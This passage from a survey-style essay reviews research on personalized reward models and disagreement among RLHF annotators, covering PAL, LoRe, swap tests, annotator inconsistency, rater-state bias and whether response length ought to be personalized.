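A new user needs only $K$ weights, because the prototypes and the network stay fixed. For a simplified version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per user grows roughly in proportion to the number of prototypes. In the best earlier result without prototypes, it grew with the number of dimensions $D$ used to describe a response. But the proof requires on the order of $D^2$ users, which is about a million for 1,000 dimensions.

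PAL's result on summaries of Reddit posts belongs with the simulations in the previous section, because the researchers used a version of the dataset in which length determines the label. The summaries are real, but a majority of users are simulated to prefer the longer one and a minority the shorter one. PAL predicted 92.8% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained with DPO. For users who were not in the training data, it reached 91.6% after ten labels each, compared with 55.4%.

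The researchers also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's real choices between generated images. There, even a version with a single prototype, in which everyone has the same taste, outperformed the best earlier model. They suggest that existing datasets may contain little variety in taste, because annotators often follow strict rubrics and a few users supply much of the data. To test PAL on more varied preferences, they tinted some images and made one group of users prefer red tones and the other blue. PAL then reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

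In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) likewise assigned tastes to their users. They created 10,000 users in two or four preset groups, with an average of 8 or 16 labels per user.

### Forty workers who compared summaries

The original Reddit data also record which worker gave each label. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used these records to cluster real people. Forty workers had labelled pairs in both the training and test splits, averaging nearly 2,000 training pairs each.

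The researchers trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict the workers' choices while learning an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each worker. They then grouped 21 of the workers into two clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and trained a reward model for each cluster.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Single model for all 21 workers | 52.1% |
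| First cluster | 53.2% |
| Second cluster | 52.7% |

Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the separate models are better aligned with the two groups, but the evidence is weak. If the 21 workers supplied an average share of the pairs, the test set had about 12,000 pairs, and the accuracy for each cluster has a random error of about 0.6 points. The gains of 1.1 and 0.6 points are only about one to two times that error. The paper also doesn't report the single model's accuracy on each cluster, so one cluster may have been easier to predict. Dividing the workers at random and training two models in the same way would be a useful control.

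The embeddings show little sign of structure. The paper highlights seven pairs of workers whose eight-number embeddings have a similarity beyond ±0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1. We would expect seven or eight such pairs among 21 random embeddings of that size. The reward model experiment used 16 numbers per worker, and the strongest similarities the paper lists for it are 0.45 and −0.38. Random embeddings of that size would give about 15 pairs beyond ±0.45.

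All three reward models were also barely better than guessing. They had learned so little about the summaries that even perfect clusters would be hard to detect with them.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, report higher accuracy on the same data. Their method, low-rank reward modeling, doesn't sort people into clusters. It learns a few basis reward functions $R_b$ that all users share, and gives each user a set of weights:

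$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y),\qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}=1$$

One basis function might reward detail and another brevity, although the method doesn't guarantee that they will have such clear meanings. As in PAL, a new user only needs weights.

The researchers used 20 of the 40 workers to learn the basis functions and treated the other 20 as new users with 50 labels each. They ran a similar test on PRISM, in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to language models and judged the responses. After excluding people with few conversations, they had 643 users for training and 643 new ones, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. The Reddit columns average over both sets of workers. VPL, described in the previous section, infers a hidden vector for each user.

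| Method | Reddit, 100 labels per training worker | Reddit, 150 labels per training worker | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 56.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Single reward model trained on the dataset | 60.0% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 63.1% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.5% | 64.1% | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 66.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

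On the Reddit data, PAL's lead over a single reward model fell from 4.5 points to 0.4, and LoRe's from 5.6 to 2.8, when each training worker supplied 150 labels instead of 100. This was mainly because the single model improved. Each training worker had about 2,000 labels available, so even the larger sample used less than a tenth of them. A useful test would be to train the single model on all the labels and see whether any lead remains.

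Chen and colleagues point out that, because the Reddit workers followed a rubric, a lead on these data could also reflect differences in how workers read the instructions rather than in their values.

### Opinions instead of rubrics

PRISM and Community Alignment avoid the problem of rubrics by asking people what they personally prefer. Community Alignment had 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). The researchers told them to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests. The annotators started with prompts from the researchers and then wrote their own.

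If rubrics had hidden people's differences, personalized models should do much better on these datasets. LoRe's PRISM results seem to show this, since it scores ten points higher than a single reward model for new users. But fewer than four examples per person can reveal very little, since it took about 12 labels to tell apart even the two types in the earlier example.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report that they couldn't reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. They write that LoRe's developers told them in private correspondence that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected those figures. The LoRe row in the table is therefore unreliable, and the other methods' rows may be too if they used the same code.

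Other comparisons on PRISM favour the single model. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports two sets of results on a version of PRISM prepared for testing personalization. An ordinary fine-tuned reward model reached 63.3% and 63.4%, compared with 58.3% and 59.7% for VPL and 56.7% and 57.8% for PAL. The gap was larger on data from Chatbot Arena, where the ordinary model scored 67.2% and 71.1% and neither of the other two exceeded 60%. These results don't isolate the effect of personalization, because the methods also differ in how they process the text. They do show that a personalized method that outperforms a weak single model can still lose to a strong one.

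PRISM also mixes people's tastes with their choice of topic, as in the earlier example of the medical experts. Participants started their own conversations, so two people rarely judged the same responses. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a selection of 723 PRISM users with 10,935 different queries, or about 15 per user.

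### Removing the personal part of the model

Eldagla and colleagues measure the contribution of individual tastes directly. Like LoRe, their method uses basis reward functions, but it splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares, $\bar w$, and a personal deviation, $\delta_u$:

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen, pretrained reward model uses to represent a response, and the columns of $V$ are the basis functions. Weights can be negative, so one user can penalize what another rewards. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero removes the personal terms and leaves a single reward model that is otherwise identical to the fitted one, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing those terms.

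The Community Alignment experiment covered 200 English-language users, each with at least 50 usable preference pairs and a median of 225. The pretrained reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the new method predicted 67.0%. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so almost all of the improvement came from learning what these users liked as a group.

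LoRe scored about 61% on the same data, lower than the pretrained model, although it fitted 99.5% of the training pairs. It had largely memorized people's choices, so clusters of its learned weights could look convincing without predicting anything about the annotators.

Several checks make it less likely that the method suppressed individual tastes. The personal terms still added nothing when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps them small, or when they included only the 37 users with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting personal terms to five labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared weights alone. With more labels, the difference shrank towards zero.

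The researchers also ran a swap test, in which they predicted each user's choices with the weights of another user chosen at random. Accuracy should fall if the weights capture individual tastes, but it hardly changed on Community Alignment or on PRISM, where they studied 1,029 users. On synthetic users with planted tastes, a user's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong individual preference with as little data per user as PRISM provides.

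The planted tastes were much stronger than any we should expect in real data. Synthetic users disagreed about the better response on 37% of the distinct pairs, and a single reward model for all of them was right only 52% of the time. Finding these tastes doesn't show that the method would find one that decides one choice in fifty. Eldagla and colleagues say that the tests don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the model encodes differently.

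The setup could also hide some differences. The frozen representation comes from a reward model trained to give each response one score for everyone, so it may have lost some of the features on which people disagree. Restricting Community Alignment to English probably removed many of the annotators in France, Italy and Brazil, and with them some of the cultural variety the dataset was meant to capture.

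People may reveal more about their tastes when the questions are chosen for that purpose. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) also give each user weights on shared basis functions, but select each new comparison to reduce uncertainty about those weights. They report that 10 to 20 answers are enough. Real users preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

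That result is encouraging, but the default responses are a weak comparison, because responses adapted to the average user might also have beaten them. Showing that the gain came from adapting to each individual would require the same swap test on generated text, with people preferring responses adapted to themselves over responses adapted to somebody else.

Even a successful swap test wouldn't make the basis functions easy to interpret. Both Eldagla and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues point out that, without restrictions on the weights, an analyst can replace the basis functions with combinations of them and adjust everyone's weights to match without changing any prediction. An analyst who names one basis function "honesty" and another "warmth" may therefore be describing an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit equally well. Each user's overall reward function is safer to interpret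 because it doesn't depend on that choice.

### How traits can matter without identifying people

A natural way to check inferred groups is to compare them with traits that annotators report, such as age, nationality or moral values. Such studies can support three conclusions that are easy to confuse: that annotators with different traits label differently on average, that a trait helps predict an individual's labels, or that clusters found from the labels match the trait.

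The invented population of accuracy and brevity annotators shows how much these can differ. Suppose it contains 500 younger and 500 older people who supply the same number of labels, and that 25% of the younger people and 15% of the older people want brevity, so the overall share is still 20%. In pairs where the longer response is more accurate, younger people choose it 72.5% of the time and older people 81.5% of the time.

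- *Average difference.* The gap is 9 points. A study with 500 labels from each age group would very probably detect it.
- *Individual prediction.* The best guess is the longer response for both age groups. This guess is right 77% of the time whether or not the analyst knows the person's age. Knowing the person's type would raise the figure to 95%.
- *Match with clusters.* Suppose a method sorts everyone perfectly by type. Younger people make up 62.5% of the brevity cluster and 47% of the accuracy cluster, so age and cluster are related. But an analyst who tried to guess each person's cluster from age would put everyone in the accuracy cluster and miss all 200 brevity annotators.

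The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) gives an example from toxicity labelling. Earlier research by Sap and colleagues suggests that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but this doesn't mean every white annotator is.

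The paper tests whether averages for sociodemographic groups help to predict individual labels. It starts from a model that predicts each annotator's toxicity labels separately and adds layers shared by people with the same sociodemographic attribute. The shared layers should improve the predictions if these attributes explain much of the disagreement, but they made no significant difference. The paper concludes that annotators vary at a more individual level than sociodemographic groups can capture.

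This is consistent with research that finds average differences between groups. Those differences matter when a developer wants to know whether a reward model serves one group worse than another, but they don't justify using a person's demographic group as a substitute for that person's labels.

### From toxicity ratings to preference pairs

Toxicity studies give only indirect evidence about preference pairs. A toxicity label applies to a single text, so it depends partly on how strict the annotator is. If one group rates every comment one point more toxic than another group does, the two groups will still agree on which of two comments is worse. Average differences in toxicity ratings may therefore exaggerate how much the groups would disagree about preference pairs.

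Other differences don't cancel. If one group finds a dialect more offensive than another group does, the two groups may choose differently when only one of the two responses uses that dialect. The responses in a pair can also differ in qualities that toxicity labels don't measure, such as accuracy and length, and demographic groups could disagree about those more or less than they do about toxicity.

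Ryan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They selected PRISM users with at least five preference pairs, kept queries that a language model considered suitable for personalization, and then kept pairs on which five automated judges tended to disagree. The 723 remaining users had a median of 22 pairs each. This selection should favour personalization, although people may also choose less consistently on pairs that divide automated judges.

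The researchers asked Llama models of three sizes to predict which response a user preferred. One version of the prompt included the user's demographic details, and another included examples of the user's earlier choices, selected because they had improved predictions for that user. The margins of error are about 1.2 points.

| Information about the user | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
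|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Examples of earlier choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

Demographic details raised the smallest model's accuracy by 3.3 points but slightly lowered the largest model's. Earlier choices had no effect on the smallest model but raised the largest model's accuracy by 3.4 points. The largest model probably makes better use of its prompt, so its results seem more informative about what the two kinds of information contain. They suggest that a person's past choices predict future ones better than demographics do.

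The differences are small, however, and the demographic version used a prompt from another study, so the gain for the smallest model may come partly from the new wording. Repeating the test with another user's demographic details would show whether the details themselves mattered. The same control would be useful for the examples of earlier choices, because they may also teach the model what PRISM users like in general.

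Neither experiment tests whether clusters found from preference pairs match demographic or moral traits. Shashidhar and colleagues found clusters but had only worker identifiers to compare them with. PRISM includes participants' demographic details, but on that dataset Eldagla and colleagues found that one user's weights predicted choices no better than another's. Clusters built from such weights would reflect noise, and with enough traits to compare, some would match the clusters by chance. With 20 unrelated traits and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false match is 64%. An analyst should therefore show that the clusters predict new choices before looking for traits that explain them.

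## Repeat labels and audits of what the groups reflect

Suppose a method finds a cluster of annotators who pick the shorter answer on 80% of pairs, and membership in the cluster still predicts their choices on new prompts. These annotators may want concise answers. But they may also be reacting to how a short answer looks, taking "helpful" in the instructions to mean "quick to use", skipping the longer text, or working at the end of a long shift. All of these could produce the same labels, but a developer should respond to each differently.

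### Asking the same people again

We can infer little from the 80% rate about how consistent the members are. If they chose independently each time, with an 80% chance of picking the shorter answer, they would repeat 68% of their choices when shown the same pairs again. If they repeated every choice, something other than length would have to explain why they prefer the longer answer on a fifth of the pairs.

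The small repeat check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave the same rate of 68% and remains the most direct evidence on preference pairs. Its scale included "about the same", so some of the other 24 choices may have become ties rather than reversals. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a random error of about 11 points. The check also doesn't show whether choices based on length are more stable than others. No published study appears to have asked members of an inferred cluster to label the same pairs again. Comparing how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with their own earlier labels would show how much of the split lasts.

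People can be quite consistent when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The two measures of consistency aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that poor reading doesn't fully explain unstable preferences.

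Reversing labels on close pairs may do more damage than reversing the same number at random. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic-HH before training a small reward model. Reversing random pairs changed the model's choice on 20% of test pairs, while reversing the pairs with the smallest score differences changed it on 40%. The second result is a worst case, because real annotators would reverse only some of their close choices.

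Random reversals also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 to 0.29. Noisy labels can therefore make a reward model rely more on length, even if annotators care no more about it. To learn what a cluster of annotators wants, a developer should examine their choices rather than the scores of a model trained on those choices.

### Answers without a preference behind them

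Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to respond.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from confusion about it.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

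They propose to tell these apart by repeating items, rewording them, changing their order and comparing answers to related items. A genuine preference should mostly stay the same under these changes and predict what people actually choose.

The theory comes from survey research and psychology. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option changed survey results substantially, and that logically equivalent wordings could produce different choices. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than giving an opinion on an abstract issue. Non-attitudes may therefore not be as common in preference pairs as in political surveys.

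Their own data are closer to preference annotation, but they consist of scores from 0 to 100 rather than choices between two responses. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person scored two identical or very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%), and 44 of those 136 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

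The 57% figure for non-attitudes applies to the 44 cases, which the researchers selected for being inconsistent, and not to annotations in general. An inconsistent score counts as a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistencies on generic content fell into this category. Some of the changes may also reflect a shift in how a person used the scale. Someone who scores every response lower the second time could still choose the same response from each pair.

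The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is evidence that wording affects harm ratings, but the raters did not choose between responses.

Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer from this that inconsistency is biased in one direction. The scale's upper limit may partly explain the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so inconsistent annotators are hard to screen out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them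 would improve a reward model.

Asking members of the short-answer cluster to label the same pairs again would expose those who have no lasting preference. Members who always interpret "helpful" as "brief" would make the same choices again, so finding them takes interviews or clearer instructions.

### Explanations and reading behaviour

Interviews can also be unreliable. Wu gave 50 online participants 20 preference pairs each and asked them to explain some of their choices. On four trials per person, Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 trials, and some justified the choice using details from the rejected response.

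This result makes explanations weaker evidence, since someone who picked a short answer and was then shown the long one might praise its detail. It doesn't measure how often people reverse their preferences, because nobody chose again. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it, and 40% showed some form of awareness during the study or afterwards.

Reading behaviour provides a check that doesn't rely on annotators' explanations. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision. Members of the short-answer cluster who never reach the end of the longer response are probably careless. If they reread both responses and still choose the shorter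 one, carelessness is a poor explanation. Agreement alone can't distinguish carelessness from preference, because a careful reader with unusual tastes will often disagree with others.

### The annotator's state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for the effects of working conditions. It defines a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in an annotator's condition, including attention and mood. The shift becomes a confound when it affects the recorded preference. Its main hypothesis is that annotators under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The same reasoning could apply to tired annotators who choose short answers, though the paper makes no prediction about length.

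More labels may not remove the effect, as a simple model shows. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from annotators in an altered state, which raises the probability of choosing one response by $\delta$, the pooled probability rises by $f\delta$. Suppose 20% of labels come from tired annotators, who choose the shorter answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 points to the shorter answer's Bradley-Terry score. A larger dataset would only make the estimate of this shift more precise.

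Shared conditions also make annotators less informative as a group. If $n$ annotators work together and their judgements have a correlation of $\rho$ within the group, the effective sample size falls by a factor of

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

These values are illustrative. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and the size of the effect in real systems is unknown. The paper's values for $f$ and $\delta$ are also assumptions. Public sources rarely report what material annotators saw earlier, how companies assigned their tasks, or how many people do both safety labelling and preference comparisons. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper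 presents no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels.

The proposed audit would look for changes during a session, after exposure to distressing material, or across many annotators at once when working conditions change. It would also have to account for changes in topics, models and instructions. In the short-answer cluster, a preference that grows over a shift would suggest fatigue. But if members always work the same late shift, they would have to do some of the repeat labeling when rested.

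### What annotators disagree about

The content of the responses gives further clues. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, with four annotators each, and 12,000 from HelpSteer2, with three to five. They excluded disagreements in which everyone gave a tie or a slight preference. They listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 examples per dataset, and three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 new examples from each. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.59 and 0.58 on the two datasets.

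The table shows some of the causes beyond verbosity and errors.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Differences between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

In one example of an underspecified prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what such a server does, while the other imitates its command line. In an example of verbosity, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. The short-answer cluster would probably choose the shorter one, but that choice wouldn't show whether its members value concision or just didn't read the longer answer.

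Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator errors. Their examples make this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators to choose again. Many pairs of responses differ in length, so a difference in length may be present without having caused the disagreement. Comparing these shares with those for pairs on which annotators agreed would also help. The samples are small, so each share may have a random error of several points.

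### Readable features of preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict preferences without choosing them in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. Represent each response as a list of numbers, subtract one response's list from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network describes the pairs using 32 features, with about four active in each pair.
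2. Ask a language model to describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, then check the description on 300 other pairs.
3. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, controlling for the difference in word count.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers also compared the features with annotators' written explanations for 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The match is encouraging, although Wu's experiment suggests that such explanations aren't always reliable.

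The features people prefer depend on the dataset. Informal language raised a response's win rate by 7 percentage points on Reddit, whereas a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. In Arena data, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. How the responses differ also depends on how developers generate them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses differed more in style and refusals, while Community Alignment's differed more in content. A cluster of people who prefer short answers can appear only if the responses differ in length.

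A developer could apply the method to the cluster's labels alone. In Anthropic-HH, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised the win rate by 7 points. If the cluster's preference for short answers disappeared after accounting for directness, length was probably a proxy for directness. The developer would have to examine length separately, because the standard analysis controls for it. The method also finds only correlations, and its text representations probably don't capture correctness, so it couldn't show whether members choose short answers because they contain fewer mistakes.

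Movva and colleagues report that giving annotators their own weights on subjective features improved predictions on held-out pairs from Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal weights on their English-language sample of the same dataset. The studies used different features and samples, so it is unclear how much the data reflect individual taste.

### Results that would separate the explanations

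The table lists results that would support each explanation of the short-answer cluster. The tests would work best on pairs written for them, such as two answers with the same content but different lengths.

| What the cluster may reflect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A value or settled taste | Members choose concise answers again weeks later, in either order and for their own questions, but reject a short answer that omits something they need. |
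| A bias | Members choose a short answer that is worse by their own standard, then change their choice after comparing the two answers point by point. |
| A reading of the instructions | The preference largely disappears when the instructions state how to treat length. |
| Carelessness | Members miss obvious errors in short answers and often choose before they could have read the longer one. The preference weakens when they receive pay for reading time. |
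| A working condition | The same people choose short answers more often late in a shift than when they are rested. |

Repeated pairs would identify people who click at random, but not those who always pick the answer that is quicker to read. Short answers with planted errors are more informative because people who value concision should usually reject them if they notice the errors.

Such a test could be fairly small. If 30 members each judged 20 pairs with planted errors, a developer could use the 600 choices to estimate the cluster's overall error rate to within about two points, or somewhat less precisely if error rates differed a lot between members. The developer would also need to test annotators outside the cluster. If those annotators missed the errors just as often, carelessness wouldn't explain why the cluster prefers short answers.

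More than one explanation may be true, since a person can value concision and also become less careful when tired. The developer should then compare the size of each effect rather than give the cluster a single label.

### Three roles for the same annotators

Even if the members really prefer short answers, a developer still has to decide how much their preference should count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, and a developer would treat the cluster differently under each.

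In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgements to cases that the designers don't have time to assess. If the designers want detailed answers, the cluster is making mistakes, and the designers can retrain its members or overrule them. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They selected annotators partly by how well the annotators' labels matched the researchers' own.

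In the evidence role, annotators provide information that the developer lacks. For a factual question, the developer should choose people with relevant expertise, and a preference for short answers matters only if it helps identify correct answers. If the aim is to learn what the public wants, the cluster of people who prefer short answers is part of the finding, so the developer should recruit a representative sample and record the cluster's share. Removing people for disagreeing with the majority would bias the estimate.

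In the authority role, annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. The designers can't discard the cluster's votes just because they dislike the outcome. They still need a fair rule for combining votes, such as majority rule or one that gives minorities more protection. Coyne argues that the annotators should be a random or representative group and that the organization has to agree to be bound by their decisions, because being hired doesn't by itself give annotators this authority.

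Coyne recommends the extension role for style, possibly combined with evidence about what customers want. He argues that style has no objectively correct answer and that designers have a legitimate claim to decide how their product communicates. On this view, a developer may keep detailed answers even if the short-answer cluster is real and stable. But length can affect more than style, because a short medical answer may omit a warning. Coyne generally advises separating such questions, so experts could judge whether the warning is necessary while designers decide how much explanation to add.

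He also warns that vague instructions can mix the roles. An annotator who is asked for "helpful" answers may follow company policy, personal taste or a guess about what most people want. The short-answer cluster could then consist of people who understood their role differently from other annotators.

### Whether to personalize length

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, would preserve a real preference for short answers, because she considers verbosity among the qualities that are clearly appropriate to personalize. She argues that a single reward model serves an average user who may not exist, and that people with minority tastes lose the most. She proposes bounded personalization, which lets models adapt to each user but keeps factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

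This way, people who want short answers and people who want long ones wouldn't have to accept the same compromise. As evidence of the benefits, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models. Those gains don't show that clusters inferred from preference pairs would help users. The developer would also have to work out which new users share the preferences of people in the cluster.

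The case against personalization is that preferences may be too unstable to guide it, and that shared behaviour makes a system easier to audit and hold accountable. A detailed profile of each user also threatens privacy and could make manipulation easier. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, including communication style, are relatively stable, and that common safety rules can coexist with personal differences. She also wants users to be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

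Her claim about stability especially needs testing for length, because she notes that people want different amounts of detail depending on the task and its urgency. A model that learned from casual questions that a user likes short answers might leave out important details when the same person asked about a contract. If the original choices came from hurried reading, personalization would make that mistake permanent. Letting users choose the length would avoid this inference, although they would have to set it again whenever their needs changed.
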